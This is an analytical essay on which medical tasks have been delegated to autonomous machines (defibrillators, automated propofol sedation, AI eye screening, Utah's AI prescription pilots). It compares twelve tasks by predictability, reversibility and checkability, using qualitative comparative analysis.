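In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps no blood. Without resuscitation, the chance of survival drops by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute. An electric shock can restore the rhythm, but nobody can undo a shock, and one given to a healthy heart at the wrong instant can cause fibrillation. If reversibility alone determined the order of automation, defibrillation would have been among the last tasks given to machines.

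A bystander sticks the pads of an automated external defibrillator on the patient's chest, and software classifies the heart's electrical signal. On most models the bystander then presses the button, but the device won't deliver a shock unless the software has found a rhythm that needs one. The software makes the medical decision and an untrained person carries it out, which is the reverse of bone milling. The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals called for the software to recognise more than 90% of cases of strong fibrillation (sensitivity) and to correctly withhold a shock in more than 99% of readings of normal rhythm (specificity).

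Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004), in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 993 community sites such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. Volunteers at some sites learned only resuscitation, while those at others also had a defibrillator. Thirty of 128 people with cardiac arrest survived at the sites with defibrillators, compared with 15 of 107 at the others. The machines gave no inappropriate shocks, partly because volunteers put pads only on someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing, so the software rarely has to assess a normal heart rhythm.

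An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire continuously for years. If it judged the rhythm afresh every ten seconds with 99% specificity, it would give over 31,000 wrong shocks a year. It therefore examines the rhythm only after the heart has beaten faster than a set rate for a set time. Most of the remaining errors happen when it mistakes a fast but harmless rhythm for a dangerous one.

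Two prominent cardiologists, Bernard Lown and Paul Axelrod, wrote in 1972 that the implantable defibrillator was "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application". Surgeons first implanted one in a patient in 1980, and the FDA approved it in 1985. The trial that did most to widen its use, by Moss, Zareba and colleagues (2002), enrolled 1,232 people whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with the implant died, compared with 19.8% of those without.

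Inappropriate shocks were common. Daubert, Zareba and colleagues (2008), in *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II*, found that 11.5% of the 719 people with implants in that trial had at least one, and that 31% of all shock episodes were inappropriate. A surgical robot with a similar error rate would not be accepted, but doctors kept implanting defibrillators because these patients were more likely to die without them.

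The error rate turned out to depend a good deal on patience. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomised 1,500 patients to three settings of the same kind of device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| Setting | When the device treats | Patients with inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
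| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, sooner above 200 | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | From 200 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | From 170 beats a minute after 60 seconds, sooner at higher rates | 5% | 4.9% |

"Treatment" includes painless bursts of pacing as well as shocks. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so a device that waits has more evidence before it does something irreversible. The device makes this check without human involvement, and making the check stricter cut inappropriate treatment by at least three quarters without increasing deaths.

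*A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* (Denecke and Baudoin, 2022) gives implanted devices as its clinical example of systems that act with little or no human interaction. Under the delegation rule, the benefit $B$ of these devices is large enough to outweigh an expected loss that would rule out most other products. No person could do their job in time, so the strict form of the necessity hypothesis predicts their deployment without the three properties.

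### Sedasys

Propofol is a sedative that works in under a minute and wears off within several minutes. Patients like it for colonoscopies because they wake up clear-headed. But the dose that makes someone drowsy is close to the dose that stops their breathing, and there is no antidote, so an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist usually gives it in the United States. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, built Sedasys so that the endoscopy team could give propofol without either specialist.

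The machine infused the drug while it monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by prompting the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and it cut the dose if the patient was slow to squeeze. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, the machine could lower the dose on its own, but a clinician had to approve any increase. Insulin pumps also started out able to lower the dose on their own but not raise it.

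Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, randomised 1,000 patients to Sedasys or ordinary sedation, in which the endoscopy team gave older drugs. Sedasys did better on the main measure, which combined how far and for how long a patient's oxygen fell too low, averaging 23.6 against 88.0. But the trial didn't compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the service it was supposed to replace.

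An outside panel recommended approving Sedasys (AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*), but the FDA refused in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. Its objections included that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The FDA approved the system in May 2013 for healthy patients having routine examinations of the bowel or the upper gut (Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013)). The approval also required an anaesthesia provider on call.

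Sedasys was sold from October 2014 to March 2016, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and only a handful of US hospitals bought it. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* is the fullest account of why. The machine cost 150 to 200 dollars a case, compared with 600 to 2,000 for an anaesthesia provider, but the hospital didn't get the saving. Insurers paid it a single bundled fee for a colonoscopy, which had to cover equipment and drugs, while an anaesthetist who came in to give propofol billed separately. A hospital that switched to the machine therefore took on a cost that someone else had been paying, and nobody could bill for the machine's work. The machine itself could cost up to 200,000 dollars, which adds 200 dollars a case when spread over 1,000 cases.

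One hospital's use of Sedasys supports this better than anyone's opinion does. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used the machine for every eligible colonoscopy patient. After seeing the cost of the disposables and the longer set-up, the hospital used it only for patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way. Michael Volk, the hospital's head of gastroenterology, still thought it was safer and more pleasant for those patients, and said others might start using it if Medicare separated the anaesthesia fee from the procedure fee.

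The anaesthetists did resist Sedasys, but the effect of their resistance is harder to judge. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics lists their society's opposition first among the causes, along with the limits on the machine. The two are connected, because the FDA's restrictions addressed some of the society's concerns. Few colonoscopy patients are in perfect health, so excluding the sicker ones shrank the market, and keeping an anaesthesia provider on call reduced the savings. When Sedasys was withdrawn, however, the anaesthetist who had chaired the society's review of it told AORN that he was disappointed.

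Fear of lawsuits may also have deterred some buyers. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, told AORN that some centres wanted to use Sedasys in place of an anaesthesia provider, which the approval didn't allow, and that most facilities would not accept the liability. Ethicon denied that safety played a part in its decision to stop selling the machine. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and found it more efficient. It understood from the company that the decision was purely economic.

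Johnson & Johnson was also cutting jobs and restructuring its device business at the time. A product with modest sales might have survived in a smaller company.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works well if it starts early, but many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs the eyes, and the software returns one of two results: see an eye specialist, or come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result. No doctor reads the images. The FDA authorised it in April 2018.

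*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the software with an expert reading centre that had better images. The trial recruited 900 people at ten clinics, and 819 had usable results. The software found 173 of the 198 people whose disease needed a specialist (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Around 24% of these patients had the disease, which is high. In a clinic where 10% have it, 1,000 screenings would produce about 87 correct referrals and 95 unnecessary ones, and miss 13 people.

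Neither kind of error is terrible. An unnecessary referral leads to an extra visit, where the specialist corrects the mistake. A missed patient is normally screened again a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly. If the second miss were independent of the first, only 1.6% of people with the disease would be missed twice. The real share is probably higher, because an eye that the software misreads once may well look much the same the next year.

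The software's task is highly predictable because the photograph doesn't move, but taking the photograph is less predictable. In the US trial, staff could get a usable result from 96% of participants, sometimes after widening the pupil with eye drops. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a similar Google system in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of the images, often because the room was too bright. Patients with rejected images had to travel to a specialist even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

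Uptake of AI eye screening has been slow. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted 15,097 claims for it between 2018 and the middle of 2023, or about one for every 2,000 of the nearly 30 million people in the United States with diagnosed diabetes. The count leaves out screenings that clinics didn't bill for, and insurers had no dedicated billing code until 2021, but the total would still fall far short of routine use after any plausible correction.

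Payment is again a likely reason. Medicare has paid around 45 dollars a screening, which has to cover the camera, the software fee and staff time. A clinic with few diabetic patients would struggle to recover those costs. The benefit of catching eye disease early goes to the patient and the insurer, years later. The developer has removed another obstacle by accepting liability for the software's errors and carrying malpractice insurance.

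AI eye screening benefits patients who would otherwise go unscreened. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening at their ordinary appointment or to a referral for a standard eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, compared with 22% of the referral group.

### AI systems that renew prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first place where an AI system could, in principle, renew a prescription on its own authority. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how it works. A patient confirms their identity on a website run by the company Doctronic. A chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

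Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to renewing drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

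The legal basis is a waiver of state law, which reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's legislature created an office in 2024 that can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Under the contract, for 12 months the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against the doctors whose names appear on the renewals. Injured patients can still sue, and either side can end the arrangement at any time. The state can't waive federal law. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

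Another company, Nolla Health, started a pilot in September 2026 that goes a step further, to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that it covers only creams and other topical treatments for acne that isn't severe, and that the software has to choose from treatments that people approved in advance. Both pilots move the doctor's check from before the prescription to after it, and then thin it out:

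| Doctor's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

Sampling takes longer to find rare errors than common ones. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and doctors check 10% of renewals, then of every 10,000 renewals they will see one wrong one on average and miss the other nine.

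Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the first five months' results. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing 720 and sent 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 renewals and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and agreed with all but about 22. About 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious. State officials are content with this level of caution, and say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

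These numbers are weaker than the 99.2% agreement that, according to Fortune (2026), the company quoted at launch. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, which measured whether treatment plans matched and did not test renewals. Some accounts of the pilot give a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as right if either of two doctors accepts it. Under that rule, adding more doctors can raise the figure but not lower it.

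A bigger weakness is that the reviewers, who work for Doctronic, judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to learn something, the reviewer probably didn't know it either. The Missouri radiation clinic had the same problem, because its check relied on the same faulty instrument. State officials concede in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their blood tests, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. They add that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

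The office decided against requiring full medical records, because about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular doctor and would lose access. It told Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and to record the reasons if they refused. It argued that the riskiest drugs were off the list, including those that need routine laboratory tests. But the list attached to the contract includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set from blood tests. The memorandum also calls for a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It removes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requires questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner.

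Doctors' organisations object to the idea behind the pilot. The American College of Physicians argues that a doctor may notice that a patient is getting worse when the patient requests a renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept the pilot going and promised to involve the board more. Officials have since ordered an independent evaluation and told Doctronic to remove a clause from its terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", although it had advertised malpractice insurance.

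Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. The contract ends that phase after 250 patients, so either few people had used the service or the state was keeping the check in place for longer than planned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in the first three months, but because a doctor approved each renewal, that record reflects the doctors' checks as much as the system's performance. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The pilots show which tasks a state will allow to be delegated, but not yet that those tasks can be delegated safely without a doctor's approval.

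State officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

### The products that met the conditions and still stalled

Sedasys and AI eye screening are awkward cases for the task-property account because both score better overall than defibrillators, which are in hospitals, airports and people's chests. Neither product scores high on every property by the strict definitions. When Sedasys sedates a healthy patient for a routine colonoscopy, conditions change within limits that sensors can follow, so predictability is medium. Reversibility is fairly high because an overdose that someone notices wears off within minutes, with breathing support if necessary. Verifiability is also fairly high because monitors show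 continuously whether the dose is right. Eye screening works from a still image, and a specialist can correct a wrong result later. Anyone with the right training can reread the photograph, and only the need for expert judgement keeps verifiability at medium.

Neither Sedasys nor the eye-screening system had a buyer who gained from using it. The hospital paid for Sedasys, but the insurer would have saved money. A clinic pays for eye screening, but the savings come later and go to others. The three properties may make delegation acceptable without giving anyone a reason to pay for it.

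The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Companies publish trials of products they want to sell but say little when they stop selling them. Ethicon's public explanation for withdrawing Sedasys was one sentence about priorities, and its sales figures are secret. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics drew its official list of causes from published articles, including newspapers and magazines, so the list doesn't independently confirm what reporters wrote. The people AORN interviewed each had a stake and tended to emphasise the cause closest to their own work. The gastroenterologist talked about fees and set-up time, and the nurse anaesthetist, who has a law degree, talked about liability.

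Sedasys is also a single withdrawal, and its price, the payment rules, the restrictions on patients and the company's reorganisation coincided, so their effects are hard to separate. No hospital bought it under a different fee system. Loma Linda's decision to cut back its use before the withdrawal is the closest thing to a test, and it points to cost.

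## Comparing the cases: which properties separate deployed from stalled autonomy

Nobody can tell from Sedasys alone whether its price, its restrictions or the payment rules made it fail. Comparing it with other tasks helps a little, because an explanation that fits Sedasys should also fit insulin pumps, bone mills and stitching robots. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, is a method for sets of cases this small. Researchers use it to test whether a condition is necessary for an outcome, so that the outcome never occurs without it, or sufficient, so that the outcome always follows, rather than to estimate average effects. The twelve tasks compared here are barely enough for QCA, since Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, puts the minimum at 12 or 15 cases, and *QCA for field research* (2025) describes the method as useful for 10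 to 50.

### Grades for twelve tasks

Predictability, reversibility and verifiability, as defined at the start, are each graded 2 for high, 1 for medium or 0 for low. "Wide, lasting use" means that for at least the past five years the machine has been an ordinary option for patients who need the task.

| Task | Predictability | Reversibility | Check before commitment | Check afterwards | Authorised | Wide, lasting use |
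|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active bone milling | 2: clamp holds the bone | 0: bone is gone | 1: good for the plan, weaker for alignment | 2: X-ray against plan | Yes | No |
| Radiosurgery in the skull | 2: tumour stays fixed to the skull | 0: dose stays | 2: second calculation, phantom | 0: overdoses can stay hidden for years | Yes | Yes |
| Prostate waterjet | 2: clamps hold instrument and probe | 0: tissue is gone | 1: surgeon judges the map | 1: surgeon judges the cavity | Yes | Unclear |
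| Hair harvesting | 1: cameras follow the scalp | 0: ruined follicle | 1: doctor sets area and limits | 2: staff count damaged follicles | Yes | No |
| Biopsy positioning | 1: ultrasound follows the gland | 2: robot moves the guide again | 2: line shows on the live picture | 1: a clean sample is ambiguous | Yes | Unclear |
| Suturing bowel | 0: each stitch moves the next site | 1: surgeon can redo it for a while | 1: surgeon judges the stitch plan | 1: position shows, leaks may not | No | No |
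| Gallbladder dissection | 0: live tissue moves and bleeds | 0: duct stays cut | 1: surgeon can look before the cut | 1: surgeon can inspect | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | 1: sensor follows glucose | 1: sugar offsets a high dose | 0: response comes after the dose | 2: glucose reading | Yes | Yes |
| Defibrillation | 1: electrodes follow the rhythm | 0: shock is final | 1: device tests the rhythm, with errors | 2: rhythm shows the result | Yes | Yes |
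| Sedation | 1: monitors follow the patient | 2: drug wears off in minutes | 0: response comes after the dose | 2: monitors | Yes | No |
| Eye screening | 2: photograph stays still | 2: a later visit corrects it | 1: expert rereads the image | 1: expert rereads the image | Yes | No |
| Prescription renewal | 1: health mostly changes slowly | 1: patient can stop, but has taken the doses | 1: doctor reviews it | 1: doctor reviews it | Yes, in Utah | Too early |

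Some outcomes also required judgment. Active milling gets a "no" for wide use because German hospitals dropped it and haptic robots have overtaken it, although *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes a hospital where a surgeon still replaces knees with an active robot. Lee and colleagues' census shows that the FDA cleared the waterjet and the biopsy robot, but not how many hospitals use them.

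Hair harvesting is closer to a "yes" than the others. Venus Concept (2025) announced that it had agreed to sell its hair business, which includes a second hair-harvesting product, for $20 million. The business had sales of about $12.5 million in 2024 and used about $6.7 million in cash. Those sales are about an eighth of the $100 million a year that Dupont considers the smallest realistic market for a medical device.

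*Common Errors in QCA* (2024) warns that if many cases sit at the midpoint of a scale, the scale is often flawed. Eight of the twelve tasks score 1, the midpoint, for the check before commitment. A finer scale might separate a surgeon's glance at a duct from the planning and registration that precede bone milling, but here they get the same score.

### How many cases each property sorts

The simplest test treats a grade of 1 or 2 as a prediction that the answer is yes, and 0 as a prediction of no. The rival explanations get a plain yes or no:

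- **Need:** people can't do the task well by hand. This is true of radiosurgery, of defibrillation, and of adjusting insulin every five minutes day and night.
- **Poor human alternative:** many patients would otherwise get a worse service or none. This adds eye screening and prescription renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) names provider shortages and cost as barriers to getting a renewal.
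- **Payment:** whoever buys the machine gets the benefit or can charge for it. This holds for radiosurgery, hair harvesting, insulin and defibrillation. It fails for milling, sedation and eye screening, and nobody pays extra for a machine's stitches or dissection. The other three tasks stay out of the count.
- **Liability:** a clinician approves the action, or a company has accepted responsibility for it. This fails for gallbladder dissection, insulin, defibrillation and prescription renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a Stanford researcher's complaint that the Utah contract is murky about who answers for injuries.

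| Explanation | Sorts correctly by authorisation | Sorts correctly by wide, lasting use |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner answer | 10 of 12 | 6 of 9 |
| Predictability | 12 of 12 | 5 of 9 |
| Reversibility | 6 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Check before commitment | 8 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Check afterwards | 9 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Need | 5 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Poor human alternative | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
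| Payment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Liability | 8 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

Predictability sorts authorisation perfectly, and need sorts use perfectly. Every other explanation does worse than guessing on authorisation, and only the human alternative and payment beat guessing on use. Counting only a score of 2 as a yes doesn't make the task properties good predictors. Predictability then gets 6 of 12 cases right on authorisation. The best result for any of the four properties is 7 of 9 on use, for the check before commitment, which predicts "no" for every task except radiosurgery.

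Predictability also falls short of Mello's threshold for a sufficient condition in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which is a consistency of about 0.75. Consistency is roughly the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. Of the seven tasks with some predictability and a known record of use, three are in wide use, a consistency of 0.43. Predictability does look necessary, because all three widely used machines have it. But this is weak evidence, since seven of the nine tasks have it and three picked at random would all have it 42% of the time.

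The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because only two of the twelve tasks lack authorisation. If a property gives a 0 to exactly two tasks at random, the chance that they are those two is one in 66. Four properties with two possible cut-offs each allow eight such matches, so the chance of at least one is up to 12%. For need, the chance of a perfect split is one in 84. Neither figure accounts for the grader already knowing the outcomes.

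In QCA, authorisation and use can have different explanations. Mello uses the term causal asymmetry to mean that the reasons for an outcome are usually not just the reverse of the reasons for its absence. Here, unpredictable surroundings may be enough to keep a machine out of hospitals, even though predictable surroundings only make it eligible.

### Does an early check explain the irreversible cases?

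The clinical cases don't fit the claim in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on letting AI models build, defend and test software, that reversibility is "the single most important criterion" for deciding how far to automate an action because it "converts an error into a cost". The FDA has authorised machines for five of the six tasks that score 0 for reversibility, and machines for two of those five are in wide use. The tasks that score 2 include sedation and eye screening, whose machines sold badly.

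Under the delegation rule, a check beforehand makes up for the lack of a remedy afterwards. All five authorised irreversible tasks have some check before commitment, but so does gallbladder dissection, which nobody has authorised. Each of the twelve tasks is at least partly reversible or at least partly open to an early check, so the combined rule predicts "yes" every time. It scores 10 of 12, the same as always guessing "yes".

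A proper test of the rule would need tasks that can be neither undone nor checked beforehand, and none of the twelve tasks fits that description. *Limited diversity and QCA solution types* (Glaesser, 2022) describes this as a common problem, in which real cases cluster in a few combinations of factors and leave others empty. Here, four properties, each marked present or absent, allow 16 combinations, and the twelve tasks fill six. Perhaps nobody tries to automate uncheckable, irreversible tasks, which would support the rule. Or such tasks may be rare in medicine because a clinician can nearly always check before acting.

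Early checks also explain some irreversible cases better than others. They explain radiosurgery well, since physicists can measure the planned dose in a phantom, and milling fairly well, provided the bone stays in its planned position. They explain defibrillation poorly, because the device checks its own work, and in an early trial of implants 31% of shock episodes were inappropriate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains defibrillation better with another of its criteria, time-criticality, which compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the window is too short, nobody can approve each action, and the only choice is between letting the machine act and not automating at all. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, and someone at home alone has no reviewer. The criterion states precisely why the machine is needed, and it suggests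 that the need has to be urgent, not merely large, before people accept an irreversible action with a mediocre check.

### Pairs that differ in few respects

Counting treats every case as equally informative, but a pair of similar tasks with different outcomes can say more than ten dissimilar ones.

The waterjet and the suturing robot both work on soft tissue inside the body, can follow a plan that a surgeon has approved, and score 1 for each kind of check. The waterjet does worse on reversibility, so reversibility can't be why it is ahead. The remaining difference is predictability, because a needle drags the tissue along and a jet of water doesn't. Kilmer's kidney experiment, in which the same task failed with one initial picture and succeeded with repeated ones, supports this explanation.

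Predictability doesn't fully explain the dates. According to Kilmer and colleagues, autonomous surgery began in 1991 with PROBOT, a robot that removed prostate tissue. The first autonomous removal of a tumour mass came in 2016, and the tumours were rubber ones in silicone pads. Predictability would lead us to expect that gap. But the FDA authorised AquaBeam, which also removes prostate tissue, only in 2017. The prostate was just as predictable in 1991, so something else must account for the 26-year delay.

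Hair harvesting and defibrillation have the same four grades, yet defibrillation is an ordinary part of cardiology and robotic hair harvesting is a small business that was losing money. Since no weighting of the four properties can separate them, the difference has to come from something else, and the human alternative accounts for it. Nobody is available to shock a heart at home, but people harvest hair well. *Comprehensive Review on Hair Loss and Restorative Techniques* reports a trial in 13 men that used the robot on one side of each man's scalp and manual harvesting on the other. The robot's yield was 82%, compared with 90% by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot discarded 10.7% of the grafts, compared with 5.5% by hand, a statistically significant difference that would waste about 105 more grafts in every 2,000. *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic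 Hair Restoration Technology* found no infections or excessive scarring with either method, so safety doesn't separate the robot from manual harvesting.

**Insulin and sedation.** Each machine gives a drug, watches the response and adjusts the dose. Automated sedation scores as well as insulin or better on all four properties, yet it failed despite a good trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* reports adverse events in 5.8% of Sedasys patients and 8.7% of those who had ordinary sedation. It attributes the withdrawal to high costs and poor market acceptance, while *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* leaves open whether failures like this one come from safety, quality or money. Sedasys lasted less than two years on the market even though it had FDA approval. This counts against the claim in *Robotic Anesthesia*, written soon after the approval, that only regulation,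 and not performance or safety, was holding back fully automated anaesthesia.

Software for insulin pumps could start with a nearly harmless step, withholding insulin when glucose was low, and gain more autonomy from there. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, formalizes this kind of progression. It decides how much autonomy to allow from how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has already done on that type of task. An AI can improve its record only through work at lower levels of autonomy. An unproven AI may run pilots when errors would do little or moderate harm, but the framework restricts it when errors would be serious.

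Under that rule, a stitching robot could not start operating on patients, because it has no record in patients and the stakes are too high for it to start one. It would need a safe first step, and the nearest candidate is probably the assistant that follows the thread while a surgeon sews. *HAIF* also has no separate criterion for reversibility, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts first. The clinical record gives some support for that omission, and it suggests that the availability of a harmless first step should be graded separately.

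### Changing the doubtful grades

Predictability's perfect score depends on zeros for suturing and the gallbladder task, and both are open to challenge. Graders are supposed to assess a task after its usual preparation. Bone milling was scored with the bone clamped, but suturing was scored without the near-infrared markers that STAR used. That difference may be defensible, since surgeons don't normally mark bowel, but a robot that isn't used in practice has no "usual" preparation. With a 1 for suturing, predictability sorts 11 of 12 cases correctly. If the gallbladder task also gets a 1, because the experiments used organs that didn't bleed or move with breathing, predictability sorts 10 of 12 correctly, which is no better than guessing.

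Prescription renewal is doubtful for a different reason. Utah has waived its own law, but the FDA has authorised nothing. If renewal counts as unauthorised, predictability classifies 11 of the 12 cases correctly, compared with 9 for guessing. The other three task properties each classify one fewer case correctly than they do if renewal counts as authorised.

The case for need as a predictor depends on a strict definition of use. Under the looser definition of "deployed" given at the start (authorised, in routine practice somewhere, and still in use), milling, hair harvesting and eye screening also count as successes, and the waterjet and biopsy robots probably do too. Only suturing, gallbladder dissection and sedation remain failures, and it is still too early to judge renewal. Predicting success every time is then right in 8 of 11 cases. Predictability is right in 10, missing only sedation,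 and need is right in 6.

Which property best separates the cases depends on how strictly success is defined. Predictability separates the machines that reach hospitals from those that don't, while need separates the few that become ordinary care from those that remain in a niche. Need's score under the strict standard would drop from 9 of 9 to 8 if insulin were no longer rated "yes". That rating is debatable, because many people manage their own doses tolerably well.

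Reversibility predicts authorisation poorly even if the debatable ratings change. Surgeons can often repair a wrongly cut duct, though not without harm, so gallbladder dissection could be rated 1 instead of 0. That would lower reversibility's score on authorisation from 6 to 5. Rating hair harvesting as partly reversible, because it consists of many small steps, would help reversibility most, but would raise its score only to 7.

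### Few cases, and cases everyone knows

Twelve cases are too few to test eight explanations together. *New Zealand's Integration-Based Policy for Driving Local Health System Improvement*, which used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) on 16 cases, gives four to six conditions as best practice for that many cases. The counts above therefore test each explanation separately and can't show how two of them work together.

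More cases would help only if they were chosen differently. These twelve are familiar because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and people rarely write product histories of machines that a company dropped quietly. A fairer sample would start from a complete list, such as all 49 robots in the census, and grade every step of every operation, including the steps that surgeons still do by hand. The surgeon controls every movement of 42 of those robots, so grading the steps they help with would supply the negative cases that this set lacks.

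According to Bruce, four companies now have pilots in Utah: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. All four work under the same state office, so state law can't explain differences in their progress.

### Grades given with the outcome in view

Anyone who knows that stitching robots have stalled will find it easy to see bowel as unpredictable. The usual remedy is a second grader, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

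$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of grades on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The table has 48 grades for task properties: 11 zeros, 23 ones and 14 twos. Two people grading at random in those proportions would agree 37% of the time. If they actually agreed on 36 of the 48, or 75%, kappa would be about 0.6, which most researchers would call moderate or fairly good. The 12 disputed grades could still include both of the zeros the result depends on, so which grades are disputed matters more than the value of kappa.

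Agreement between graders may well be poor. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes objective conditions for autonomy as a historical challenge for roboticists, and a single researcher assessed the robots in the census. Grading from summaries also introduces errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots are at level 3, but gives suturing as an example of their work. The three robots at that level mill bone, harvest hair and position biopsy needles. A grader using that review would have marked suturing as authorised, and predictability would have lost its perfect score.

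A second person grading the tasks would share the same bias if they also knew the outcomes, just as the Missouri clinic's repeated checks shared the same faulty chamber. Giving graders a description of each task without the product's name or fate would be better. Grading tasks that have no outcome yet would be better still. Robotic clot removal after a stroke is an obvious candidate, because the two leading explanations predict different outcomes for it.

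Experiments can avoid hindsight by setting the properties in advance. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave students five tasks to hand to an AI agent, chosen to vary in privacy, severity of error and reversibility. For example, searching a folder for a payment deadline is fully reversible, but emailing a professor isn't. The email also puts the student's reputation at risk, so a difference in results between those two tasks could come from the stakes rather than reversibility. A cleaner version would keep the email and vary only whether the student can recall it after sending.

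### Properties that engineers create

A leg moves, so bone isn't predictable on its own. In the hospital that still uses an active knee robot, the team clamps the knee to the robot only after checking the registration against the scan. The robot also provides some of the predictability. *Advanced surgical tool* describes a built-in program that stops the cutting and sounds an alarm. A predictability score of 2 therefore reflects completed engineering as much as the properties of bone.

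Causation could run the other way. If companies spend money on clamps and trackers for operations with a large market, demand makes those operations more predictable, and predictability will seem to explain which machines exist even if it didn't influence what anyone chose to build. The 12 of 12 on authorisation would then partly reflect where engineers had already put their effort.

Each task should therefore be graded twice, before and after engineers modify it, with a record of the expense and any harm to patients. A free leg would get a 1 and a clamped leg a 2, while unmarked bowel would get a 0 and marked bowel perhaps a 1. Long, rigid clamping may have injured nerves in German patients. Some preparation is also impossible outside a laboratory. According to ZME Science, the gallbladder experiments avoided bleeding, breathing and fogged camera lenses by using organs from dead pigs.

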